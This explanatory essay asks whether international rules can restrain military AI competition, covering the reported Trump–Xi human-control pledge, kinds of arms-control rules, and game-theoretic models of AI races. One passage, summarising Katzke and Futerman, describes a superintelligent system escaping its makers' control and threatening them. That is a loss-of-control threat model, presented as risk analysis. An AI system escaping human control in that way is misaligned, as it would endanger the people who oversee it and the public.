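# Can rules restrain AI in military competition when rivals can ignore them?

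## What does it mean for a rule to bind a state that can ignore it?

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No inspector checks compliance with the rule, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the written statements from the talks contains it.

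Armies now use AI to sift intelligence, propose targets and steer drones, while private companies train general-purpose systems that soldiers and spies can also use. Governments have responded with declarations, guidelines and proposals for treaties. A government can refuse to sign these, or sign and then ignore them, and no higher authority can make it obey. Some analysts conclude that such rules restrain only scrupulous governments. Others point to bans that have held even though nobody could have forced states to respect them, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

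If a company breaks a national law on AI, a regulator can fine it, a court can order it to stop, and the police can enforce the order, all without the company's consent. Rules between states, by contrast, depend largely on consent. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The nearest thing to a police force is the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such measures.

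Scholars disagree about whether law needs police. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that a community can enforce its law by excluding those who break it from the benefits of cooperation, as medieval Iceland did. They give the World Trade Organization as a modern example in a short summary of the article, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011). A country that breaks the trade rules can lose trade benefits, but nobody sends troops. However, exclusion hurts a state in proportion to what it gains from cooperating with others, and a great power that expects a decisive lead from AI may think the loss is worth accepting.

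A rule can legally bind a state without changing what the state does. The dispute over military AI is mostly about whether rules bind in practice, meaning that a government acts differently because the rule exists.

### The sceptical argument

James Carlini, a technology strategist, writes in International Policy Digest that the people most likely to abuse AI are the least likely to accept limits on it, and that without every major actor a rule amounts to "self-imposed constraints". The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress established, similarly judged that Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban on AI weapons "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, which summarises an article by the law lecturer Mark Tsagas, describes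 how this worry keeps even governments that favour rules from turning statements of principle into operating rules.

The argument runs in four steps, and each rests on something that evidence can test.

1. AI gives a military advantage, so a state that holds back gives up something its rival can take. The test is whether competition in AI really rewards the side that breaks the rules.
2. No authority can compel a state to keep a rule. Few people dispute this. What they dispute is whether a rule can still restrain a state that nobody can punish as a court punishes a criminal.
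3. Violations are hard to see. Here the answer may differ between an army's weapons and the training of the most capable AI systems, so each needs its own test.
4. Restraint therefore falls only on those who choose it. The record of earlier weapons rules bears on this conclusion, as does the record of the present rules on military AI. So do two questions about the future: whether other states would answer cheating in time, and whether they can restrain those who refuse to agree.

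*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to control it. States have mostly given up using chemical weapons but have kept nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering.

Even without a world police force, a state that breaks a rule can face consequences, because other states can copy the violation, arm themselves in response or cut off trade. CNAS claims that in the heat of war, armies are restrained by fear of enemy reprisal, not by international disapproval. If that is right, a rule may work between enemies who do not trust each other, provided each can hurt the other.

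The US commission's own recommendations support this view. It wanted Washington to seek statements from Moscow and Beijing that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI's chapter summary, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, concedes that nobody could verify such statements but says they could still be stabilising. A state that is confident its rivals are not automating their nuclear command has less reason to automate its own.

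This is hard to reconcile with a general contempt for Russian and Chinese promises, unless the difference lies in the incentives. An autonomous weapon may give its owner an advantage in battle, while an automated launch system could accidentally start a nuclear war that destroys its owner too. The commission did add that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order might automate launches regardless of what their rivals do. Even so, its position suggests that the sceptical argument is strong for some uses of AI and weak for others.

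### Kinds of rule

People on both sides of the argument use "rule" for very different things, and the differences affect what a rival can get away with.

| Kind of rule | What it is | Example | How others would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A shared standard of what states ought to do, whether or not it is part of the law | The ancient prohibition on poison | By observing conduct |
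| Political commitment | A stated promise between governments, without legal force | The Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain missiles | By observing conduct, and from what members disclose |
| Treaty without verification | A written agreement that binds its parties under international law, with no agreed means of checking | The Biological Weapons Convention | From voluntary reports and each state's own intelligence |
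| Treaty with verification | A written agreement that binds its parties under international law, with agreed means of checking | The Chemical Weapons Convention | From inspections |

The understanding between Trump and Xi is a very weak political commitment. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

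Historically, the rules further down the table have not consistently been stronger. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to make little difference to whether an agreement succeeds. States broke a binding prohibition on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success without legal force. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre attribute such restraint to the fear that a rival would respond in kind. They still consider formal texts useful for clarifying what each side expects of the other.

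A legally binding agreement need not provide for verification, and many do not. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states claim. At lower levels, states report on themselves or only consult one another when one has a concern. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements provide no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

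These figures cover what agreements provide for, not what states can find out. Wan and colleagues count the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but according to Lamberth and Scharre, the two sides relied on their own intelligence to check those agreements. A treaty can work well enough without inspectors if it forbids something a satellite can photograph, such as a missile silo, but a satellite can't see the algorithm inside a drone.

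For now, the weaker kinds of rule look more likely for AI. Deeks (2023) expects rules on national security AI to develop the way rules on hostile cyber operations have, through small groups of states and unilateral statements. She thinks a regime like the nuclear one is far less likely, and that global agreement will be very difficult without an international crisis.

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement. Enforcement is the penalty that other states, or an institution, impose on a violator. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can establish that a state has broken it, but punishing that state is up to governments. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, contrasts that convention, with its strong institutions, with the old rule against expanding bullets,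 which she regards as fragile because enforcement is weak.

Complying with a rule can also be easy. The ban on blinding lasers has held remarkably well, but CNAS notes that it is narrow enough not to hamper armies much, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy briefly. When a state never wanted what a rule forbids, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would act if the forbidden thing were valuable.

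A vague rule is even easier to comply with. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues, relying on a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was an AI intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, which had processed stale data that still listed the school as a military compound. By their account, the people in the chain of decision deferred to the system. If this account is right, a rule that requires only human involvement would not have forbidden the strike, because humans were involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, made the general point to VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

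### Three ways a rule can fail

Carlini worries about states that will never sign, while the US commission worried about states that would sign without intending to comply. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

A state can refuse to join an agreement, becoming a holdout. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions, though 111 other states did, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly, as Wan and colleagues record. A holdout breaks no promise, and inspectors cannot check it because it has not agreed to let them in. Military AI already has holdouts. According to Lagona's *A Race Without Rules*, 85 delegations attended a summit in A Coruña in February 2026, but barely thirty signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

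A state can also join an agreement and cheat in secret. This is easy with AI when the forbidden feature is software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a government could admit inspectors, wait for them to leave and then update the code, which is far quicker than building another missile. Verification is meant to deal with secret cheating, which is especially dangerous for the states that comply because they keep holding back, believing their rival is too.

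A state can also leave a treaty openly, as the United States and Russia did in 2019 when they abandoned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after more than thirty years. An open departure at least gives the other parties notice, but their options depend on the response window, the time a state has to detect a violation and act before the violator's gain becomes decisive. The window may be long if the treaty limits missiles that take years to build in quantity. It may be much shorter if a state has prepared a breakout and only has to install software on drones it already owns. A breakout is a rapid move past an agreed limit to gain a lead before others can respond.

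### Weapons and frontier AI

Rules on AI can cover its military use or the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Military use includes software that advises commanders as well as autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. People who are concerned about one are not always concerned about the other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, complain that AI researchers often concentrate on the long-term implications of superintelligent AI when regulating military applications is the pressing near-term concern.

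Politicians tend to blur the two. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions and said it had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), refers to keeping AI in general under human control and does not mention military decisions. Trump said that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and then announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details of these guardrails.

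The distinction matters because outsiders can see different things in each case. A weapon with forbidden software may look just like a permitted one. But training a frontier system takes compute, the chips and data centres on which AI runs, and Lamberth and Scharre regard these as physical resources that governments can track or withhold. This control weakens after training, because a finished model needs much less compute to run and a thief can copy it.

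Companies build most frontier AI, so a government that accepted a limit on its development could impose that limit at home through its own courts and police, though rivals would have to judge whether it was willing to do so. Rivals would have less reason to count on those courts and police to enforce a limit on military use, because the army is part of the same government that made the promise. Neither limit can fully replace the other, since a general-purpose model that a company trained for civilian customers may also be able to help an army carry out cyberattacks.

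## Does competition in AI reward the side that breaks the rules?

Sceptics start from the claim that a state which holds back on AI gives its rival an advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can show when that advantage makes breaking a rule worthwhile. This depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both sides keep the rule, both break it, only the rival breaks it, or only the government breaks it.

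### A promise between rivals

Suppose two states promise to respect a limit on AI, and each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep its promise. The table shows one state's score for each outcome, where higher is better. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these scores in his tournaments between strategies.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival breaks the limit |
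|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps the limit** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **This state breaks the limit** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If its rival keeps the limit, a state earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the limit, the state earns 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Each state therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

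Exchanging promises doesn't change these payoffs. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will keep the limit knows it can get 5 instead of 3 by breaking it. A promise would matter only if breaking it reduced the state's payoff by more than 2, the gap between T and R.

### The same choice, again and again

States usually deal with each other for decades. In 1950 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the mathematician John Nash told them repetition changes the problem. Nash described a strategy now known as "grim", in which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then defects for ever. If the game has no fixed end and both players care enough about the future,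 neither can gain by abandoning this strategy while the other uses it.

How much governments must care about the future depends on how long cheating can go unnoticed. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a year, a gain next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same gain today. Let n be the number of periods for which cheating goes unnoticed.

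1. A state that always keeps the limit, facing a rival that does the same, earns R in every period. With later periods weighted by δ, the total is R/(1 − δ).
2. A state that cheats earns T for n periods. The rival then notices and stops cooperating, so the cheat earns P in every period after that. Its total is [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ, which rearranges to:

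δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so restraint holds if detection takes six periods but fails if it takes seven. The margin is narrow. Keeping the limit forever is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it goes unseen for six periods and 30.9 if it goes unseen for seven.

The agreement in this calculation is self-enforcing, needing neither trust nor an outside enforcer, because each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argues that states can likewise realise common interests without a sovereign above them, sometimes without even negotiating. Patience and quick detection can substitute for each other. A less patient government, with a δ of 0.8, would keep the limit only if its rival noticed cheating within three periods, while one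 with a δ of 0.95 would keep it even if detection took thirteen.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that always cheat are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. Under the grim strategy, one false alarm ends cooperation for good. The calculation also covers only two players, and *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* lists the number of players among the main influences on whether states cooperate, along with shared interests and the weight of the future.

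The result no longer holds when the reward for cheating is large enough. If T were 10 instead of 5, restraint would last only if rivals noticed cheating within two periods. If T were above 21, a state with a δ of 0.9 would cheat even if its rival noticed after one period.

A decisive lead undermines cooperation even more, because the formula holds only if the victim can retaliate once it notices the cheating. If cheating brings a lead that lets one state disarm or dominate its rival, the rival can't punish it, and both states face the same incentives as if they played the game only once. Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither can be rewarded for holding back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

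### When each side wants restraint if the other does

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state would rather cheat a cooperative rival than cooperate with it, whereas in a stag hunt it would rather cooperate. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, so he deserts only if he fears that his partner will.

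In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything) is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing against a restrained rival therefore leaves a state 8 points worse off than holding back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it gained 2.

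With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

That conclusion depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, yet their table scores it only one point below a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 93 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. The required confidence falls again if a mutual race would be nearly as disastrous. Both states could prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

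Some heads of AI companies say they would cooperate if their rivals did, as in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man speaks for a government.

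In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and show how rising danger could change each side's incentives. In their model, two firms advance a technology. Each advance raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the extra profit, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also fit competition between the United States and China.

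If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In a simpler version of the model, this also happens when each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be reckless and never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

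### A race to cut corners

In these games a state either keeps a rule or breaks it, but a developer under pressure can also keep most of a safety standard and skimp on the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of partial compliance in a race among several teams to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

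A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, cutting corners gives a team little advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety teams would choose under three assumptions about what they know. If the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

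| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in this example because each team is less likely to win. Lower safety matters to a team only if it would have won anyway, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by reducing safety. But extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, since the winner is then likely to be a highly capable team that had little need to take risks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

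More surprisingly, teams take more risks when everyone's capability is public. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the runner-up would drop almost all precautions to overtake it, because losing is worth nothing to the runner-up. So the leader settles on 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A team that doesn't know any team's capability can't tell whether slightly less safety would win the race, so it takes fewer chances.

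The information in the model is about how capable rivals are, not whether they are keeping an agreement, so this result doesn't necessarily count against all openness between them. A government that learns its rival is a month behind may hurry, but one that learns its rival has stopped may feel able to stop too. Ideally, an inspection would show whether a rival is keeping an agreement without revealing how close it is to winning. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they find that less hostility always reduces the danger. In the two-team race with full information, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

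The model can't show whether an agreement would hold, because its teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to a rival that stops complying. Some experimental evidence fits the model's account of how close competition affects behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind and to what the opponent does. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses that they had not preregistered. The races were also short, and the risk fell on individual players, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

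### The argument that racing defeats itself

People who favour a race to superintelligence usually believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then argue that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

They argue first that the race could lead to war. If superintelligence could neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Secrecy would be unlikely to prevent this, because data centres that large are hard to hide. If the rival's spies got in, it could steal the research and keep up, and the race would not produce the lead that justified it. A rival might also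 decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

They then consider loss of control, where people can no longer restrain what an AI system does. They take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and worse. Only a very sudden jump in ability could put one state so far ahead, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave little time to develop controls, and a system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped control. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so a race meant to save liberal democracy might end it in the winning state.

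This argument addresses only one case for racing, so it has less force against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains. It also doesn't prove that a frightened government would hold back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would change its decision.

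### The dispute over what winning is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a similar view as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so gaining capability always makes the state more secure and pausing alone always makes it less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both states, even though the risk of one is what could make racing unattractive. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while harm from badly controlled AI lies in the future.

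If a decisive advantage is possible, a rule that relies on punishing cheats later is nearly useless, so an agreement would have to stop them before they got far ahead. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) doubts that the United States or China would accept any limits on superintelligence. He thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible because governments can hide or falsify software and data. But he allows that the two powers may still cooperate where their interests overlap, for example to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. Ferguson discloses that he invests in many AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns Americans who favour racing that at most one side can win, and that it might not be theirs.

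In one of the five essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon questions whether a lead in AI would be decisive. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody could test the plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys and other means of delivery. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still retaliate, and later periods would still matter. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may race or attack anyway.

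Those who stress the shared danger of AI see the competition as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that states which understand the risks would most prefer that nobody race, then racing alone, then a mutual race, and last of all holding back while the rival races. On this view, a rule mainly has to give each side confidence that the other will hold back, so even imperfect verification may be valuable.

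Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that both sides of this dispute could be right under different conditions. They compare the winner's advantage with the harm from losing control, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When states fear catastrophe less than a rival's victory, both race, especially if they are nearly level. When they fear catastrophe somewhat more, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and when they fear it more still, both pause regardless. In some cases the leader pauses but the state behind races on because it sees a chance to overtake, so an agreement that satisfies the leader may not restrain its rival.

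A pause is more feasible when there is less to gain from winning. Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control of AI is growing, but they rely partly on polls and on open letters by experts, which are weak evidence of what governments think. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

Others see AI as a contest between economies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it "industrial-base competition over inputs" such as chips, energy and skilled people. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it. They think China supports arms control because it would cheat while American companies obeyed the law, and because it wants to slow down the leader. They want Washington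 to deny China advanced chips and to develop AI as fast as it can.

Their conclusion about cheating doesn't follow directly from their premise. In ordinary industrial competition a lead is rarely permanent, so a state that cheats has to face its rival's response. If the payoff from cheating were 3.5 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, restraint would survive a detection delay of fifteen periods. The industrial view gives a stronger reason to doubt that states want a general limit at all. If both expect AI to make them richer, both may prefer open competition to mutual restraint, leaving no bargain to make. They might still agree on narrow rules against accidents that neither wants.

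Most of this dispute concerns frontier AI, and autonomous weapons may have different payoffs. Ferguson argues that people can't react fast enough to stop an attack by thousands of AI-guided drones, so only an AI-guided defence will work. If so, an army that keeps a human in every decision loses to one that doesn't, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But better drones seldom settle a rivalry at once. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian makers now bring out new products within weeks, which suggests that any one advantage may not last. Reciprocity may then be possible, if armies can see what their enemies' weapons are doing. Automated nuclear launch is closer to a stag hunt, since neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake.

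The two governments may want different outcomes. Suppose Washington would prefer mutual restraint, while Beijing would rather race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, its best choice is to race too, because holding back alone is its worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player is tempted to cheat. Washington would make the same choice if it wrongly believed that Beijing preferred to race, so a mistaken belief about a rival could start a race that neither side wanted.

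## How can a rule restrain a state that nobody can punish?

In a repeated game, a state observes a limit because it expects its rival to retaliate if it doesn't. People who think norms restrain states accept this, but they say governments have other reasons to hold back. Governments care about their reputation, find some weapons repugnant and tend to obey their own laws. A rule can also show two enemies where both should stop. War can weaken all of these reasons.

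### Fear of retaliation in kind

Under reciprocity, an army treats its enemy as the enemy treats it. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a note on a political scientist's book about the laws of war, the legal scholar Eric Posner applies the same condition as in the repeated game, that a state must lose more from retaliation than it temporarily gains from cheating. He describes two cases in which reciprocity fails. A rule may handicap a state so much that the state would gain from breaking it even if the enemy broke it too. Or the rule may handicap the enemy so much that nobody can expect the enemy to comply.

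Treaties on war once made reciprocity explicit. Under the "si omnes" clause, a treaty applied only if every state in the war had joined it. The law also allowed reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop its violations. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* says that states removed these open forms of reciprocity when they updated the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War. But *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that reciprocity still strongly influences how states interpret and apply the law.

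Reciprocity can restrain a rival in wartime only if the victim can recognise a violation and retaliate, and the rival has something to lose from retaliation. A state that is about to be conquered, or that expects to win within days, may not fear retaliation.

### Reputation

A state can suffer more for doing something if it has promised not to. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Without the treaty, Moscow could legally have built a large defence, and Washington would have answered with its own or with another suitable measure. Chayes and Chayes argue that building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship and damaged cooperation for years. Such consequences could make a promise matter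 in the prisoner's dilemma.

States at war have little goodwill left to lose with each other, so reputation has to work mainly through allies and neutral countries. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers argued that the United States could not lawfully use force over the Soviet missiles without approval from the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think this argument contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike, though they don't claim it decided the matter. Kennedy's brother Robert later said that the organisation's vote had turned the United States from an outlaw into a country acting lawfully with twenty allies.

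A rival at war will therefore care about its reputation only if it needs help from states that would object to a violation, and only if those states believe it committed one. A government whose main supplier doesn't object to its violations can ignore much of the outrage from other states.

### Stigma and the nuclear taboo

Stigma, by contrast, makes leaders reject a weapon as unacceptable without first working out whether it would be useful. The best-known example is that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain why the United States held back in the later wars, since its enemies had no nuclear weapons. In her account, American officials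 came to regard using the bomb as illegitimate, partly because of public opposition around the world.

Critics reply that leaders also had practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons, including the risk of a wider war and the fear of setting a precedent. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with either a nuclear or a conventional strike. They randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

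The experiment does show some aversion to nuclear weapons, since fewer than half chose the nuclear strike when both options were equally effective, and indifferent people should have split about evenly. But a taboo is weak if so many people abandon it for a better chance of success. Those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed mainly worried that other countries might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to reciprocity than to moral revulsion. However, the survey measured what the public would support in an imaginary crisis, while Tannenwald's evidence largely concerns officials who faced real decisions.

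Stigma can restrain a rival in wartime only if the rival's leaders, or the people they depend on, share the revulsion at the weapon and still feel it after learning that the weapon works. Lamberth and Scharre think simple, complete bans help to stigmatise a weapon because they make any use of it unacceptable.

### Domestic law and military training

Once a government joins a treaty, the treaty's rules often become part of national law and officials' routines. Chayes and Chayes argue that following an established rule saves officials from having to weigh its advantages and disadvantages every time. Anyone in the government who wants to break the rule openly then has a lot of persuading to do.

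The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that tests follow the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned testing components of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check every proposed test. The unit usually approved a test because the device had too little power to work as a real component or was limited in some other way by its design. Chayes and Chayes say that the unit applied its rules conscientiously.

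The Soviet Union had no way to confirm this, because the rules were secret and outsiders could not necessarily see the features that made a device legal. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A rule can therefore restrain a government without reassuring its rival, which may respond as if the rule didn't exist.

Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* argues that the laws of war succeed only if the warring states comply and their armies can control their own soldiers. Training can make a rule habitual for soldiers who have no time to consult a lawyer.

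Domestic law will restrain a rival in wartime only if its lawyers and officers can refuse or at least delay an illegal order, and its leaders can't easily change the law. Democracy doesn't guarantee either condition. Chayes and Chayes cite a 1972 US appeals court ruling that Congress may set treaties aside if it wishes.

### A line both sides can recognise

Two enemies may both want to limit a war without knowing where the other intends to stop. A rule can help them coordinate by marking a line in advance. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In 1940 Germany and Britain were both avoiding deliberate attacks on each other's cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake and restraint collapsed.

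A vague line also invites a state to test it. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union first put radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought American silence over the earlier radars had encouraged this decision.

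Coordination works in wartime only if each side prefers mutual restraint to unlimited fighting and both understand the limit in the same way. Armies must also rarely cross that limit by accident, or each side must be willing to believe that an accidental crossing was unintended.

### Do states comply because of the rule?

The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all their obligations under international law almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes quote the claim but note that, as far as they know, nobody has supplied evidence for it. They ask how one would count compliance, given that Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They say the realist view, that states keep promises only when it suits them, is equally impossible to prove.

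Chayes and Chayes nevertheless think it more useful to assume that states tend to comply. States choose which treaties to join, and they negotiate for years to make each treaty fit their interests. When they fall short, it is often because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to comply, or because the changes take time. On this view, clarifying the rules and helping states carry them out will usually achieve more than punishment. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

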